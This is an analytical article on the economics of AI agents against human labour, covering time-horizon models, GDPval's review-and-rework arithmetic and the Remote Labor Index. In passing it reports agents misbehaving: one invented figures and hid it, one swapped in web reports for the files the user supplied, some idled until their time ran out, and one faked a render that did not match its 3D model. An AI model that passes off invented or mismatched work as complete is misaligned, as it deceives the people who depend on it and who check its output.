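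In the same records, successful runs on tasks near each recent model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate of $120, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. Even counting only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months. These figures probably understate agents' costs somewhat, because at any given task length an agent is more likely to succeed on the tasks that need fewer tokens. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3 noticeably but did not produce an upward trend. The run records are better evidence of the trend than the chart is. Ord's hourly rates for agents are closer to a worst case, in which every run uses up its budget.

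### From cost per run to cost per success

Suppose an agent reads 4 million tokens and writes 500,000 on a task that takes a qualified person four hours. At the $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the run costs $12.00 + $7.50 = $19.50, or $4.88 per human hour. If half of such runs succeed, each success takes two runs on average and costs $39, or $9.75 per hour of work delivered. Ord's rates don't include this adjustment for failed runs. He defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which it fails half the time, so o3's $350 an hour there would be $700 per hour of work delivered.

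Dividing by the success rate assumes that someone can tell good runs from failed ones for free. If an engineer who costs $120 an hour needs half an hour to judge each run, checking adds $60 to every $19.50 run. Each success then costs ($19.50 + $60) / 0.5 = $159, or $39.75 per hour of work delivered. That is about four times the cost of tokens alone, but still about a third of the engineer's rate. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, includes the cost of both this review and redoing failed work.

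Erol and colleagues define the "cost-of-pass" as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. METR (2026) notes in a survey of ways to measure ability that this equals the expected cost of a correct answer if repeated attempts are independent. Repeated attempts are seldom independent, as METR found with GPT-5.

Suppose an agent attempts 30 four-hour tasks, of which it always passes ten, always fails ten and has even odds on the rest. One $19.50 attempt at each task produces 15 successes at $39 each, as the simple formula predicts. A second attempt at the 15 failures produces only 2.5 more successes on average, at $117 each, because the agent always fails ten of those tasks. By the fifth round, an extra success costs $663, while an engineer would do the task for $480. A company that uses such an agent should therefore give up early on a failed task and hand it to a person.

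### The half-life model

The faster an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, the faster its cost per success rises. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a human. This would hold if a long task were a series of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under this rule, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

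Success then decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. For a task that takes a person a time t:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set the left side to p and take logarithms:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.223/0.693, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and for p = 0.99 it gives 0.01005/0.693, or about a seventieth. An agent with a four-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 1 hour 17 minutes and a 99% horizon of 3.5 minutes.

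Under the model, cost also rises exponentially with task length. If a run costs $4.88 per human hour, each hour of successfully completed work costs $4.88 × 2^(t/h), where t is the task length and h is the agent's half-life. With a four-hour half-life, that is $9.75 on a four-hour task, $19.50 on an eight-hour task and $78 on a 16-hour task, and it passes the engineer's $120 at about 18.5 hours. Halving the price of tokens would raise this break-even point by only four hours, to about 22.5, while doubling the half-life would raise it to about 37.

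When Ord wrote the paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is about a quarter of the first, which is close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. Ord's curve also fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

The half-life model fits later AI models much worse. It predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes from Claude Opus 4.6's corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR's figure was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Errors in the task lengths account for part of the gap, since they also tend to lower 80% horizons. Barry's tentative adjustment for these errors, in the note for METR (2026), gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, which is still only about half of what the half-life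 model predicts from the adjusted 50% horizon.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which a number, k, sets how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls over time if k is less than 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk of failure overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

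This persuaded Ord, who dropped the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He put k at around 0.6 for most agents. With that value, the agent in the cost example would stay cheaper than the engineer on tasks up to about 51 hours long, instead of 18.5. But it would do worse on short tasks than under the half-life model, and its 99% horizon would fall from three and a half minutes to about 12 seconds.

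A falling risk does not necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because both models use only the length of each task and whether the agent passed, and nobody recorded when each run went wrong. Ord pointed out in the first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk were constant within each task, because the easy tasks keep the success rate up at long lengths and the hard ones pull it down at short lengths. METR's finding that agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time suggests that this mixture accounts for at least part of the effect.

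*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, instead of assuming that mistakes accumulate. In the simplest version, the agent's odds of success are h/t, where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. That ratio is almost exactly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it too fails for Opus 4.6.

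The choice between these curves matters most for work that has to be reliable. The half-life model, extended from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's curve gives about 20 seconds with the corrected figures, and a Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons gives about 7 seconds. Hamilton found that METR's curve and the Weibull fitted the data about equally well, and that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell them apart at very high success rates. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

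### People and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared costs without fitting a curve. They hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program checked the results at several stages of each task.

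The agents took 88.6% less time than the people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). Wang and colleagues did not estimate costs for the other two agents.

An agent that gives up early looks fast, so they also compared times on only the tasks that both people and agents completed. The time saving was almost the same, at 88.3%. This removes one bias but introduces another that favours the agents, because they mostly complete tasks that suit them, such as cleaning a spreadsheet with a short program. It also leaves out the time someone would need to discover a failure and redo the task.

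The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds half as often as a freelancer, each success costs $4.78, compared with $24.79 for the freelancer. The $20 difference would pay for ten minutes of a $120-an-hour engineer's time, enough to spend five minutes checking each of two attempts.

Five minutes might not be enough, because some of the failures looked like finished work. One agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, so it invented plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble with the company reports a user had supplied and looked for reports on the web instead. Wang and colleagues also saw agents misread the instructions and miscalculate as a result. The freelancers sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones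 and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded work involved AI tools, so the human baseline included some AI help. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results, although Wang and colleagues suspect that these workers were also less skilled. In one data analysis task, Manus failed because it couldn't navigate to the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the task correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone.

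### Prices in 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones are often advertised with an hourly rate. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in a newsletter for AI engineers, described it as an automated engineer for less than $6 an hour. OpenAI had given the newsletter's staff early access with generous limits, and they ran more than 20 billion tokens through the model. In their tests it produced 33 tokens a second, or 118,800 an hour, which cost at most $5.94 at no more than $50 per million tokens.

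This is the price of an hour of agent runtime, so it can't be compared with Ord's rates or an engineer's wage. At this speed and price, writing 500,000 tokens takes 4.2 hours and costs $25. If those tokens complete a task that takes a person four hours, the agent costs $6.25 per human hour. If it needs only 50,000 tokens for the same task, it takes 25 minutes and costs 63 cents per human hour. With a faster connection, at 66 tokens a second, the model would cost nearly $12 an hour to run, but each task would cost the same. The calculation also seems to leave out the tokens the model reads. Latent.Space adds that the cost rises well above $6 an hour when Astra divides its work among several agents running at once.

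An agent's runtime may also depend more on its instructions than on the task. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents that were told to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra ran about 12 times as long, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran only about twice as long. In 14 of 158 Astra runs reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. Sleeping uses few tokens, so those runs would have a low cost per hour of runtime even though part of that time produced nothing.

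A more useful figure for a buyer is the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person. METR (2026) calls this the expenditure horizon. On Ord's chart, it would be about $240 for GPT-5, where the model and the engineer both cost $120 an hour. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that was confirmed on retesting, so their expenditure horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest horizon was about $3,000, or about 20 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

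METR included the cost of the experiments that the agents ran to test their ideas, which made up 70 to 90% of the total cost in most runs. It thinks a better setup would have wasted less on experiments but probably would not have changed the horizons much. An hourly rate based on tokens alone would leave out most of the cost of this kind of research.

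## GDPval: the cost of a task once review and rework are counted

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on professional tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare models' work with that of professionals, then calculated how much a professional would save by trying a model first, after accounting for the time and cost of checking and redoing its work. GPT-5 finished the tasks 90 times as fast as people did, but counting review and rework cut the gain in speed to between 12% and 39%.

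### The tasks and the graders

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it looked at occupations that people do mainly on a computer and picked those with the highest total wages. The 44 occupations include social workers, film editors and real estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five rounds of human review. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web, and delivers a spreadsheet.

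The main scores come from 220 of these tasks. An expert in the occupation sees the request and two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional. Without knowing which is which, the expert decides which is better or calls a tie. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each result. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original round, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

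The grading was not perfectly blind. For example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who judged the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

### Task time, wages and review time

The person who wrote each task reported how long it takes in practice, without being timed, and other experts corrected figures that looked wrong. The average was 404 minutes, or about six and three-quarter hours. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied each task's hours by the median US wage for the occupation, which gave an average of $361 a task. These experts would probably cost more than the median wage, but so would expert reviewers, so the error mostly cancels out when one cost is divided by the other.

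A summary table in the first version of the paper lists a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, 41% more than the figure used to calculate the savings. The median is five hours and the longest task takes 100 hours, so a few long tasks have a large effect on any average.

Review time, unlike task time, was measured. Software recorded how long experts took the first time they graded each task, and the average was 109 minutes, worth $86. This could overestimate review time in practice, because a grader has to read an unfamiliar request and compare two pieces of work, while a professional who hands over a task already knows what it involves. It could also be an underestimate, because a grader only has to choose the better piece and explain why, while an accountant who signs a client's tax return has to be sure that it is right.

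The agent's own time and cost come from OpenAI's records of the runs. The published ratios imply that GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents per task.

### Three ways to count the savings

Let M be the agent's time, R the review time, H the time a person needs, and p the success rate, meaning the chance that the reviewer finds the agent's work good enough. In a hypothetical case, M is 5 minutes and p is 0.4, while R and H are the paper's averages of 109 and 404 minutes.

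The simplest calculation covers the agent alone and divides H by M, which gives 404/5, or a gain of about 80-fold. A company would get that gain only if it used every output unread, including the 60% that weren't good enough.

With one attempt, a professional runs the agent once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it fails. Every task then takes M + R, and a share 1 − p of tasks takes another H:

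one attempt = M + R + (1 − p)H = 5 + 109 + 0.6 × 404 = 356 minutes

This saves 48 minutes, or about 12% of the original time.

With repeated attempts, the professional runs the agent again after every failure. There is always one attempt, a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. With no limit on attempts, these probabilities add up to 1/p, so the average task needs 2.5 attempts:

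repeated attempts = (M + R)/p = 114/0.4 = 285 minutes

This is the cost per success again, measured in minutes and with review included. A professional who gives up after n failures and does the task by hand would need:

n attempts = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p + (1 − p)ⁿ × H

That comes to 328 minutes for two attempts and 311 for three.

One attempt saves time if M + R + (1 − p)H is less than H, which simplifies to M + R < pH. Repeated attempts save time if (M + R)/p is less than H, which is the same condition. Both therefore break even at the same success rate:

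p = (M + R)/H = 114/404 = 28%

The agent's speed hardly affects the break-even success rate, because even an instant agent would have to succeed 27% of the time. The length of the human task, H, matters much more. If GDPval's professionals overstated their task times by 28%, as the stockroom managers in Senegal did their working day, H would be about 316 minutes and the break-even rate would be 36%. If H were the 9.49-hour average, the rate would be 20%.

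Patwardhan and colleagues report these gains for four OpenAI models, where a figure below 1 means that using the model takes longer or costs more than working by hand:

| Model | Success rate | Speed: agent alone | Speed: one attempt | Speed: repeated attempts | Cost: agent alone | Cost: one attempt | Cost: repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
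| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o looks like the best model when its work goes unchecked, but the worst once someone reviews it. Its success rate is too low to break even, so retrying adds to the loss. The paper defines the success rate as how often experts preferred the model's work. However, CoinGeek, a news site, reported that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons, so the 39.0% in the table probably includes ties.

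The table also uses the average success rate and the average task time, although models succeeded less often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and an agent succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it succeeds on 20%. The averages are still 40% and 404 minutes, but most of the failures are on long tasks, so redoing them takes an average of 299 minutes per task instead of 242. Adding 114 minutes for the agent and the review brings the total to 413 minutes, slightly longer than working by hand. The published gains are therefore probably too high, though nothing in the paper suggests a gap in success rates as wide as the one in this example.

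### Scores in 2026

Success rates have more than doubled since then. In February 2026 the best was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons. This is the latest round of scores against human professionals that OpenAI has published with a model release. Using the same five minutes of agent time and the original review and task times, the savings are now:

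| Model | Wins or ties | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 175 min (2.3×) | 134 min (3.0×) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 183 min (2.2×) | 137 min (2.9×) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 194 min (2.1×) | 142 min (2.8×) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 246 min (1.6×) | 169 min (2.4×) |

The savings in money are slightly larger. If a GPT-5.5 run cost $5, several times as much as a GPT-5 run, one attempt would cost about $146 a task, including review and rework, compared with $361 for a professional.

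Review takes 109 of GPT-5.5's 175 minutes per task. Even if an agent never failed, each task would still take 114 minutes, a 3.5-fold speedup, unless people learned to check its work faster or stopped checking it. Halving the review time would cut GPT-5.5's total to about 120 minutes, which would help its users almost as much as eliminating its failures.

Brand and Burnham split GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties. Counting the ties reduces the time for one attempt from 276 minutes to 219. Ties should count if the aim is to match a professional. Brand and Burnham also prefer the combined figure, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

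Agents may also now take longer than five minutes. OpenAI estimated in September that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents use ordinary computer programs. If GDPval tasks took as long, the break-even rate would rise to 37%, and one attempt with GPT-5.5's success rate would take 210 minutes. But the formula assumes the professional waits while the agent works, and someone who can do other work in the meantime loses much less time.

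*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its July models, instead reports scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is rated 1,748, and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494. On the usual chess rating scale, graders should prefer Sol's work to GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. But as Brand and Burnham point out, the original GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so p can't be calculated from its ratings.

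Larger gains on GDPval seem to go with faster growth in use, though only loosely. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in business customers' use of the company's most capable models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). GDPval gains therefore account for about 12% of the variation in growth, and with only 19 types of department, the link could be chance.

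### Errors that reviewers miss

So far the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad result. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. To include it, let b be the chance that a result the reviewer accepted contains a serious error, over and above the chance of one in a person's own work, and let L be the loss when that happens. Everything now has to be in dollars:

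one attempt = M + R + (1 − p)H + pbL

repeated attempts = (M + R)/p + bL

Repeated attempts carry the larger risk, because every task ends with an agent's work instead of only a share p of them. The two strategies still break even with human work at the same success rate:

p = (M + R)/(H − bL)

If bL is as large as H, the agent costs more than a person even if its reviewer accepts its work every time.

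An example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, gives an idea of L. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer. At a tax rate of 15%, losing the whole exclusion would cost her $37,500.

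Suppose a firm uses GPT-5.5 for such work at GDPval's average costs of $1 for the agent, $86 for review and $361 for a professional. Repeating attempts until one is accepted costs $87/0.849, or about $102 a task, which saves $259. If one accepted answer in 200 leads to a $37,500 loss, the expected loss is $187.50 a task and the saving falls to about $71. The saving disappears at about one in 145, and at one in 100 the expected loss is $375, more than the cost of the professional.

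A higher success rate doesn't help much. At GPT-5's 39%, one costly error in about 270 accepted answers would wipe out the savings, and even at a perfect success rate, one in 137 would. A second reviewer might catch more errors, but another 109 minutes of review would raise the success rate needed to break even from 28% to 55%.

Nobody has measured b on GDPval. The closest evidence is a second round of grading, in which other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost to a professional's. They judged about 3% of these catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is nearly 2% of all GPT-5's results. The original graders had already preferred the professional's work to these results, and the experts did not check the winning results for catastrophic errors. The original graders could also compare the model's work with a professional's,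 which makes omissions much easier to notice, while a reviewer in an office usually has only the agent's draft.

### Complete instructions

GDPval requests contain all the context the model needs. At work, people can spend much of their time finding out what the client wants and where the figures are. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. But experts rated 89% of the original tasks as well specified by the standards of their profession, so the full requests aren't unusually detailed for work that one professional hands to another.

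The problem is greater for people who would otherwise do the task themselves, because they would not have needed to write the instructions down. If writing them takes half an hour, the break-even rate rises from 28% to 36%, and one attempt with GPT-5.5 takes 205 minutes instead of 175, which is still about half the time the task takes without the agent.

Brand and Burnham also note that GDPval gives the model only the files it needs, while an office worker has to find them among many others. They contrast it with APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks in which the files include duplicates and unrelated projects. The best score on that test was 30% when they wrote. Later in 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5% on an updated version, so irrelevant files alone no longer seem to be a major obstacle.

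GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticizes GDPval's choice of occupations, arguing that a benchmark should cover the fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and biology, instead of the largest parts of the economy. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the group's own benchmark in November, the best model scored only 12%. An agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks would save time only if running it and reviewing its work took less than 12% of the human time, and on GDPval review alone takes 27%.

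### Preferred work and usable work

The formula requires the share of results that a professional could use, but GDPval measures how often experts think a model's result is at least as good as a human's. A model's result can be better than a poor piece of human work and still not be good enough to use. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about whether graders judged the work as a paying customer would or relied on superficial features.

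A result that loses the comparison can still be usable. When the second group of experts rated GPT-5's losing results, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of these results bad or catastrophic, and preferred the model's work in another 23%. If only the bad and catastrophic results count as failures, GPT-5 failed on about 18% of tasks instead of 61%. One attempt would then take 185 minutes instead of 360, a speedup of 2.2 times instead of 1.12. This assumes that every result that won or tied was usable, which nobody checked. Even so, changing the definition of success affects the estimate for GPT-5 about as much as moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 does.

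Some of the losses came from faults that were easy to fix. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt telling the model to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. This eliminated the squares and raised the model's win rate by 5 percentage points. When the model gets one attempt, each percentage point saves about four minutes a task, so the longer prompt saved about 20 minutes a task.

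### Retries and failed drafts

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, and METR found that they seldom are. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 30% of tasks, always fails on 50%, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. Its overall success rate is 40%, as in the example above, so trying it once and doing the task by hand if it fails still takes 356 minutes on average. But after a failure, a second attempt has only about an 8% chance of success. A professional who retries once, and does the task by hand if both attempts fail, needs 405 minutes on average. That is one minute more than without the agent, and 77 more than the 328 minutes needed if the attempts were independent.

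Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula undervalues retries, because a professional would adjust the instructions after seeing what went wrong and would review the next version faster. That is plausible when the failure is a missing section or the wrong file format, but less so when the model can't do the task. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, given the failures so far, is above the break-even rate. The formula's treatment of retries matters less at GPT-5.5's success rate, because few tasks need a second attempt and retrying saves at most 41 minutes.

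The formula also assumes that the professional starts again from nothing after a failed draft. If the draft saves a quarter of the work, one attempt at a 40% success rate takes 5 + 109 + 0.6 × 0.75 × 404, or 296 minutes instead of 356, and the break-even success rate falls from 28% to about 4%. Most bad drafts probably contain something useful, such as a layout or a list of sources. But a draft with invented figures can take longer to correct than to replace, and the freelancers Wang and colleagues recorded were slower when they handed whole tasks to AI. GDPval doesn't show how much work a failed draft saves, because nobody in the study had to finish one.

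## Remote Labor Index and Epoch's staff tasks: whole jobs held to a paying client's standard

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of freelance projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for paying clients. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same briefs and asked judges whether a reasonable client would accept the results. GDPval's graders instead chose the better of two pieces of work, which doesn't show whether a customer would have paid for either. In October 2025, the RLI judges accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%.

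### Projects with known hours and prices

The researchers hired experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients post jobs, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 after checking. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. In one, the client supplies pictures of new earbuds and asks for 3D models of the earbuds and their case, plus five short animations for advertising.

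The projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60. The medians are lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few very large projects pull the averages up. The longest took 450 hours, and the most expensive cost $22,500.

The professionals reported the hours and prices themselves, and nobody timed the work. Some gave a fair price for redoing the job instead of what a client had paid. Brand and Burnham consider the hours somewhat realistic because they correlate well with the prices. But the same person usually reported both, so anyone who exaggerated one may have exaggerated the other. The average reported price and hours imply a rate of about $22 an hour. The freelancers the researchers recruited, however, had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. These freelancers may have sold the researchers their better-paid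 work, or forgotten some of the hours it took.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or contact with the client, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because agents could already do many of those projects. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and are concentrated in design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling.

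### How the judges decide

Three judges each read the brief, look at the professional's version and then examine the agent's. A judge passes the agent's work if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judge must excuse similar flaws in the agent's. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

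Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Upwork used checklists in its own test on 322 completed jobs. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent failed the job if it missed any critical one, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*.

RLI's judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but judges of any skill would mostly agree when almost everything fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of the results at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The audits are better evidence that the grading was accurate. The researchers rechecked every result that had passed, and two of them regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found no good work that the judges had rejected.

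Each judgment took 11.4 minutes on average, about a tenth of the time GDPval's graders spent, although the projects are four times as long. Most failures were easy to spot. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing parts in 36% (one video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes), and corrupt or unusable files in about 18%. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer as agents improve, so a client may need more than 11 minutes to check a good agent's work.

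### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, the best agent in the original test, passed six projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. With 240 projects, the work-sampling formula gives Fable 5's result a margin of error of ±4.6 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the best agents would probably score higher now.

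The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, which differs from the 15.8% figure because the test was interrupted. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that US export controls had stopped the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those, which gives 16.1%, while 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240.

Part of the improvement since 2025 comes from better working conditions. In the original test, agents generally had an hour and at most $30 per project. In the new one, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent also inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety didn't test the old models under these conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. But Claude Opus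 4.5 scored only about 4% even after an earlier round of upgrades to the time limit and software, which suggests that better models account for much of the rise.

The new conditions also cost more. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the average run in 2025 cost $2.34. The Center for AI Safety chose the cap so that few runs would reach it, so the average Fable 5 run probably cost less. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer if it fails. On a project with the average price of $632.60, a 15.8% chance of avoiding the fee is worth about $100, so the attempt loses money on average if the agent spends its whole budget. On a project with the median price of $200, the attempt is worthwhile only if the run and the checking together cost less than $32.

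The center also tried to replace its human judges with an agent, after adjusting it to match their overall pass rate on older models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while people passed 6.3%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work the agent accepted. One brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and a client in a hurry might not open it either.

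The center found no sign that agents do worse on projects that take people longer. If anything, their success rates rose slightly. Current models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A time horizon calculated from these results would therefore mean as little as one for the video tasks METR tried.

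### What a price measures

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang et al., 2025) had already scored models in dollars by testing whether they could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering. RLI extends this to many other kinds of freelance work.

Measuring work in hours counts an hour of typing the same as an hour of contract law. Clients pay more for the lawyer's hour because fewer people can do the work, so a price reflects the scarcity of the skill as well as the time. Unlike a time measurement, it also shows that somebody wanted the result enough to pay for it.

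But a price depends on things that have little to do with the work. An animator in a city with low rents may charge $200 for a clip that an equally good animator elsewhere would sell for $600. Either might accept less in a slow month, or from a client who bargains well. A freelancer who agrees to a fixed fee may charge extra to cover the risk that the job takes longer than expected. A client may pay more for someone with a long record of satisfied customers, because a failed project could delay everything that depends on it.

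The estimated value of an agent's work can vary several-fold depending on the hourly rate used. At RLI's prices, a 28.9-hour project is worth $633. At the average wage in GDPval, about $54 an hour, the same hours would be worth $1,550, and at the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, nearly $3,500.

AI may also be changing freelance prices. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles studied almost 50,000 Upwork freelancers between 2021 and March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became a better one, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. If competition from AI cut the price of a $200 project to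 $150, an agent that completed it would earn a quarter less for the same work.

RLI avoids this problem by keeping the original prices, most of them from the five years before the test and none adjusted for inflation, but the projects and prices gradually become outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A sample taken now would probably contain different projects.

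### Counting projects or dollars

Suppose a benchmark has four projects worth $50 each and one worth $1,800. An agent that completes only the four small ones has automated 80% of the projects but 10% of their value, $200 out of $2,000. If it completed only the large one, the figures would be 20% and 90%.

RLI reports both measures. The table gives the original results, with the number of projects worked out from the published rates.

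| Agent | Projects passed | Share of projects | Value of projects passed | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
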